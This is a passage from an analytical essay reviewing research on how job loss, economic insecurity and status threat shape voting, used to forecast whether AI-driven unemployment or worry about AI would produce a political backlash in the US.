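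*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (2021) covers federal elections from 2000 to 2016 and finds that turnout fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots. It did not fall in counties more exposed to import competition, although both shocks lowered incomes by similar amounts. Perhaps voters think a government can stop imports but not machines. If they also think it cannot stop AI, job losses could lead more people to withdraw from politics than to demand new laws.

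### Insecurity without job loss

*Economic insecurity and political preferences* (Bossert, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives effect sizes for a different kind of insecurity, calculated from changes in household income over the past five years. Losses raise the score, gains lower it by slightly less, and each change counts for 10% less each year. Someone whose household income fell from £30,000 to £20,000 last year scores 10, in thousands of pounds. If the fall came two years earlier, the score is 8.1, and if the income has since recovered, the score is about zero.

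The table shows what a rise of one standard deviation in this score predicts, after adjusting for current income, employment and recent unemployment.

| Data | Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| British panel, 1996–2008 | Supports any party | +0.8 |
| British panel, 1996–2008 | Supports the Conservatives | +1.1 |
| German panel, 1990–2018 | Supports any party | +0.9 |
| German panel, 1990–2018 | Supports the centre-right CDU/CSU | +1.1 |
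| US survey, 2016 | Stated chance of voting for Donald Trump | +2.1 |
| US survey, 2016 | Stated chance of voting for Hillary Clinton | −1.7 |
| British panel, 2016–18 | Says Britain should leave the EU | +1.0 |

These effects are small, although the Brexit figure is about a quarter of Leave's margin in the referendum. When the researchers adjusted for people's party preference two years earlier, the effects on support for any party fell by about half, and in fixed-effects models most of the results were no longer statistically significant. Bossert and colleagues attribute this to party loyalty, which changes too little from year to year for the method to work well.

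The bigger problem for a forecast about AI is that the score is based on past income. A translator who has earned a steady £30,000 but dreads being replaced scores zero. So the study is better evidence about people whose income has been falling than about people who expect it to fall.

The paper tests whether insecurity changes how people vote by making them unhappy. If it did, the estimated effect of insecurity should shrink when the model includes life satisfaction, but it does not. Insecurity therefore seems to affect party support by some other route, which is a reason not to assume that whichever of insecurity and job loss hurts people more will also anger them more.

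### What job loss changes, and for how long

Margalit (2013) surveyed the same Americans four times between July 2007 and March 2011, when the financial crisis put millions out of work. He examined the effects of a large drop in household income, a drop in how secure people felt in their jobs, and job loss. These shocks made people more supportive of welfare spending. Job loss had the largest effect, raising the probability of supporting more spending by 22–25 percentage points, while a fall in income had a much smaller effect.

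Republicans and independents changed their minds most, so a layoff brought left and right closer together. Margalit found that Democrats moved less only partly because most of them already favoured more spending. Views on unrelated subjects such as global warming changed little, so it is unlikely that people who lost their jobs had become more left-wing in general.

But support for welfare spending fell again as people found work, and more often among voters on the right. Margalit describes the change as a provisional response to an immediate need. People who escaped the crisis became less supportive of welfare, so overall support in the country fell. He cites a Swedish panel study by Linna Marten with very similar results, in which people back in work held the same views as people who had never lost a job.

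When displaced workers find jobs within months, as many Britons and Australians did in the redundancy studies, their demands fade and few people are angry at any one time. If AI shuts workers out of their occupation, their anger should last as long as their unemployment.

Some political effects of losing a job last for years. Barros and Schmeißer linked Brazilian employment records to party membership and candidacies for local councils. Losing a job made people over 12% more likely to join a party than similar people who had kept theirs. It also made them 6% more likely to run for the council in the first election cycle after the layoff and up to 28% more likely in the next two. These increases are relative, and only a small share of people join parties or run for councils to begin with. Some candidates may have run because they wanted a council seat as a job, rather than as a protest.

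### What a layoff announcement does to an election

The largest American study, *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026), uses data on counties rather than individuals. It matches about 85,000 layoff notices that employers filed under the WARN Act to county election results from 1996 to 2024. It counts a layoff as sizeable if it affected at least 50 workers and about 0.6% of the county's labour force within three months. The typical sizeable layoff affected 206 workers, or 1.1% of the labour force. The study compares each county that had a sizeable layoff with up to four counties in the same state that had similar voting records and unemployment but no such layoff.

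At the next elections, Republican votes fell by 0.32 points as a share of all adult citizens and Democratic votes rose by 0.18, so the Democratic margin grew by 0.50 points. That is about as much as it grows when a county's unemployment rate rises by one point. Turnout fell by 0.14 points. Survey data suggest that few people switched parties, and that some Republican-leaning voters stayed at home while more Democratic-leaning ones turned out. The layoffs did not detectably change who won, and there was no clear sign that voters punished the party in office.

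Probably only part of this effect comes from the laid-off workers. If a county has about 1.5 adult citizens for each member of its labour force, a layoff of 1.1% of workers affects roughly 0.7% of potential voters. In these counties about 29% of adult citizens vote Republican. So if every Republican voter among the laid-off workers had stayed home, the Republican vote would have fallen by only 0.2 points, less than the 0.32 that Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found. A few very large layoffs could explain the difference, but more likely some of the reaction came from partners, colleagues and neighbours.

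The effect was about as large after the researchers accounted for the jobs that employers later cut, which also suggests that the news itself mattered. This is probably the closest political equivalent to the German finding that rising regional unemployment lowers the life satisfaction of people who keep their jobs.

It is less clear which party AI layoffs would help. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which layoff notices moved voters to the right, but also studies in which individual job losses reduced support for the governing party, whichever party it was. The effect they found was also local, with little sign of it in neighbouring counties. News about AI reaches every county at once, and a comparison between counties can't detect a reaction they all share.

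### Money or status?

The best-known version of this dispute is over Donald Trump's victory in 2016, and it shows how hard it is to tell fear from hardship even with good data. *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) used a panel that interviewed the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. Losing income or looking for work did little to move people towards Trump, which counts against the claim that people "left behind" economically elected him. People moved towards him when their own views on trade and China had become closer to the Republican candidate's, or when their preference for hierarchy over equality had grown.

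Mutz reads these as signs of status threat, a fear among white Americans, Christians and men that their group is losing its dominant position. She also doubts the economic explanation because people who lose a job rarely blame the government for it, and because unemployment had been falling for the whole year before the election.

The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data. In his first critique, described in *Does “status threat” explain the 2016 presidential vote?* (2018), he argued that the data cannot separate material interests from status threat because the two are too closely entangled. Someone who opposes trade with China may be worried about national pride or about factory jobs. In *Response to Morgan* (2018), Mutz objected that one of his sources relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted, which are known to overstate turnout.

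Morgan's second reply is more technical and more damaging. In the passage printed in *Continuing discussion of status threat and presidential elections* (2019), he notes that in her model a preference for hierarchy raised people's warmth towards the Republican candidate by 0.206 in 2012 and 0.184 in 2016, so it mattered no more for Trump than it had for Mitt Romney. He adds that the model can't show whether anyone warmed to Trump because their preference for hierarchy had grown.

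Morgan is probably right that Mutz's title claims too much. But that doesn't support the view that hardship elected Trump, because the weak link between people's finances and their votes is the better supported of Mutz's two findings. Fiorina (2024), looking back on the exchange, observes that one researcher may treat a variable as cultural while another treats it as economic.

Her economic measures record what had already happened to a family's money and work, so they capture little about people in good jobs who expect to lose them. For AI, this is the more important gap. A job provides status as well as pay, as Marie Jahoda argued, so an accountant who fears being replaced may feel both threats at once. Kurer's account, in which people react to economic change out of concern for their social standing, seems the most plausible way to combine the two explanations.

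It also leads him to doubt that traditional welfare policy would weaken right-wing populism, since benefits don't restore anyone's position in society. Colantone is more hopeful. Quoted by Bocconi, the university behind the robot study, he points out that firms adopting robots are doing well, so there should be money to redistribute and help struggling regions. Margalit's results suggest that people who are out of work would support such spending, but that those who are only worried about losing their jobs may not think it solves their problem.

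### Whether people blame AI

These studies all measure votes for parties or support for welfare, not opposition to a technology. Someone who loses a job to a machine can respond by voting against immigration. A backlash against AI would require people to connect their troubles with AI and want the government to act.

Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) reports three survey experiments in which American workers read about the effects of automation on jobs. They became convinced that automation threatens American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, trade or immigration. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and reading a paragraph is a much weaker experience than watching software do one's own work. Still, polls about AI and jobs may be poor forecasts of votes. Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but they may not want any particular policy as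 a result. People who lose their jobs may not blame AI either, since hardly any of the laid-off Americans in Gallup's survey did.

The older studies also mostly covered different workers from those whom generative AI threatens. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* points out that research on technology and voting has concentrated on workers with low or middling skills. Researchers had treated graduates as winners from new technology, and found that they supported mainstream parties and policies that promote innovation. If AI makes graduates feel vulnerable, it is unclear whether they will turn to the radical right as factory workers have. They are used to being listened to, so they may be more likely to campaign for professional protections, such as rules requiring a qualified person to sign off work.

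### The 2026 midterms

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected votes in the US midterm elections of November 2026. In principle, the elections were a useful test of whether a backlash depends on unemployment or on worry, because worry about AI had risen sharply while unemployment was still low. Job fears should have had little effect on the vote if a backlash depends on unemployment, but should already have mattered if it depends on worry.

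People also had reasons to be angry about AI that have little to do with losing a job, including new data centres and children's use of chatbots. A retired homeowner may vote against a candidate who welcomed a data centre because she fears a higher electricity bill, while her neighbour, an electrician, may want the data centre for the work. A nurse whose own job feels safe may worry about a teenage child's use of a chatbot. Counting the homeowner and the nurse in one total of "anti-AI" voters would make job fears look more powerful than they are.

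Researchers could distinguish these grievances because each should produce a different pattern among voters. Anger about data centres should be strongest near existing or planned sites and weaken quickly with distance. Worry about chatbots should differ between parents and people without children, whatever their jobs. Fear of replacement should vary by occupation, affecting payroll clerks more than plumbers on the same street, and should be strongest among people who say they expect to lose their own job. Election returns alone can't show the last two patterns, so researchers would need to survey individual voters before and after the campaign. Until someone has that evidence, the midterms support neither kind of forecast.

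### Dating and sizing a backlash

Forecasts of unemployment from AI vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs's economists estimated later that year that the transition to AI would add about half a percentage point to unemployment while displaced workers looked for new jobs.

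The American county estimates turn these into rough political forecasts. Each extra point of unemployment goes with a Democratic margin about 0.5 points larger as a share of adult citizens, or about 1 point of the votes cast, since only half of adult citizens voted in those elections. For worry, suppose that each newly worried worker moves as far as Bossert and colleagues found for one standard deviation of insecurity in 2016. The stated chance of voting for Trump rose by 2.1 points and for Clinton fell by 1.7, which shifted the margin 3.8 points toward Trump.

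| What happens | Shift in the vote margin | Towards |
|---|---|---|
| Worry rises by 7 points, as it did in the year to September 2026 | 0.3 points | Republicans |
| Worry doubles, from 27% to 54% of workers | 1 point | Republicans |
| Unemployment rises by 0.5 points, to 4.5% | 0.5 points | Democrats |
| Unemployment rises to 10% | 6 points | Democrats |
| Unemployment rises to 20% | 16 points | Democrats |

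These numbers are too uncertain to bet on, because the first two use past income losses as a substitute for fear and the last two extend a relationship found in ordinary recessions and local layoffs far beyond the data. The table still shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of indicator. A forecast based on worry predicts a small shift that should already have begun, while one based on unemployment predicts little change now and possibly a very large one later. Layoffs one to two years before an American election affected the vote about as much as layoffs closer to it, so job cuts from late 2026 onwards could affect the November 2028 election. If Amodei is right, the shock would come by about 2030.

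The two forecasts also predict shifts towards different parties. Rising worry and rising unemployment might therefore partly cancel out in the two-party vote while both increase support for restricting AI, so election results could change little even as opinion turns against AI.

Support for new laws, however, could come more from worried workers than from people who lose jobs to AI, even if fear has only a small effect on each worker's views. Margalit's job losers became 22–25 points more likely to favour welfare spending, and there are about nine worried American workers for each one who says that AI has cost them a job. If each worried worker's support for a policy rose by 2.6 points, worry would add as much support in total as job loss does. The rise needed is probably even smaller, because the people who reported losing a job to AI were all back in work, and Margalit found that job losers'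 views mostly return to normal by then.

### What each answer predicts

The four answers concern wellbeing, and none of them says how people will vote. To get a forecast from them, one has to assume that the people AI hurts most will oppose it most. On that assumption they predict different things:

| Answer | What a backlash should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged insecurity does more harm | Opposition grows while unemployment is low, and is strongest among people who have worried for years | People worried for three years are no more opposed to AI than people worried for three months |
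| Job loss does more harm | Opposition follows AI layoffs, mainly among the people laid off | Opposition rises sharply among people in work while AI layoffs stay rare |
| Prospects matter most | Opposition is concentrated in shrinking occupations and among young people who can't find a first job | Job losers who quickly find equally good work stay as opposed as those who don't |
| Everyone's losses count | Mild opposition is spread across a large part of the workforce | Worried workers want the same policies as secure ones |

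Kurer's results fit the first row best, since routine workers supported right-wing populists while they kept their jobs. His results are hard to reconcile with the view that prospects matter most, because support for those parties also fell among people who had left routine work for something worse. Margalit's results fit the second and third rows. Job loss changed opinions far more than a fall in income did, and the change faded as people found work, though he doesn't show whether it faded faster for those with better jobs. The county study supports the fourth row, if the calculation about who stayed at home is right.

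The assumption that people who suffer more will react more strongly may be wrong, especially for those with the heaviest losses. Unemployment made people in Marienthal passive and tired in the 1930s, and the service workers Häusermann describes mostly don't vote. Even if unemployment does far more damage per person than worry, the worried could produce the larger backlash because they have more energy, are more likely to vote and still have jobs to defend. This is a good reason to keep forecasts of the political reaction separate from judgements about who suffers most.

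The answers also imply different early-warning signs of a backlash. On the job-loss view, the sign is the number of people out of work for six months or more, since those who find new jobs quickly tend to return to their old opinions. On the insecurity view, it is the number who report prolonged insecurity, which can't be measured by polling new respondents each year. If prospects matter most, it is how long displaced office workers take to find a job at similar pay. For someone who counts everyone's losses, it is the gap in support for restricting AI between worried and secure workers, multiplied by the number who worry.

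American layoff notices may soon allow a more direct test. Once California's rule on labelling AI layoffs takes effect in July 2027, researchers could repeat the county comparison for the November 2028 elections and measure the effect of labelled layoffs against that of ordinary ones of the same size. If labelled layoffs had a larger effect, especially on votes about AI itself, that would be evidence that people react to AI as a cause and not only to losing work. California alone may have too few such layoffs for a clear answer, and companies may avoid the label, as they seem to have avoided New York's checkbox. Interviews with voters in the same counties would still help, because they could show whether any reaction came from people who were laid off or from those who fear they will be next.
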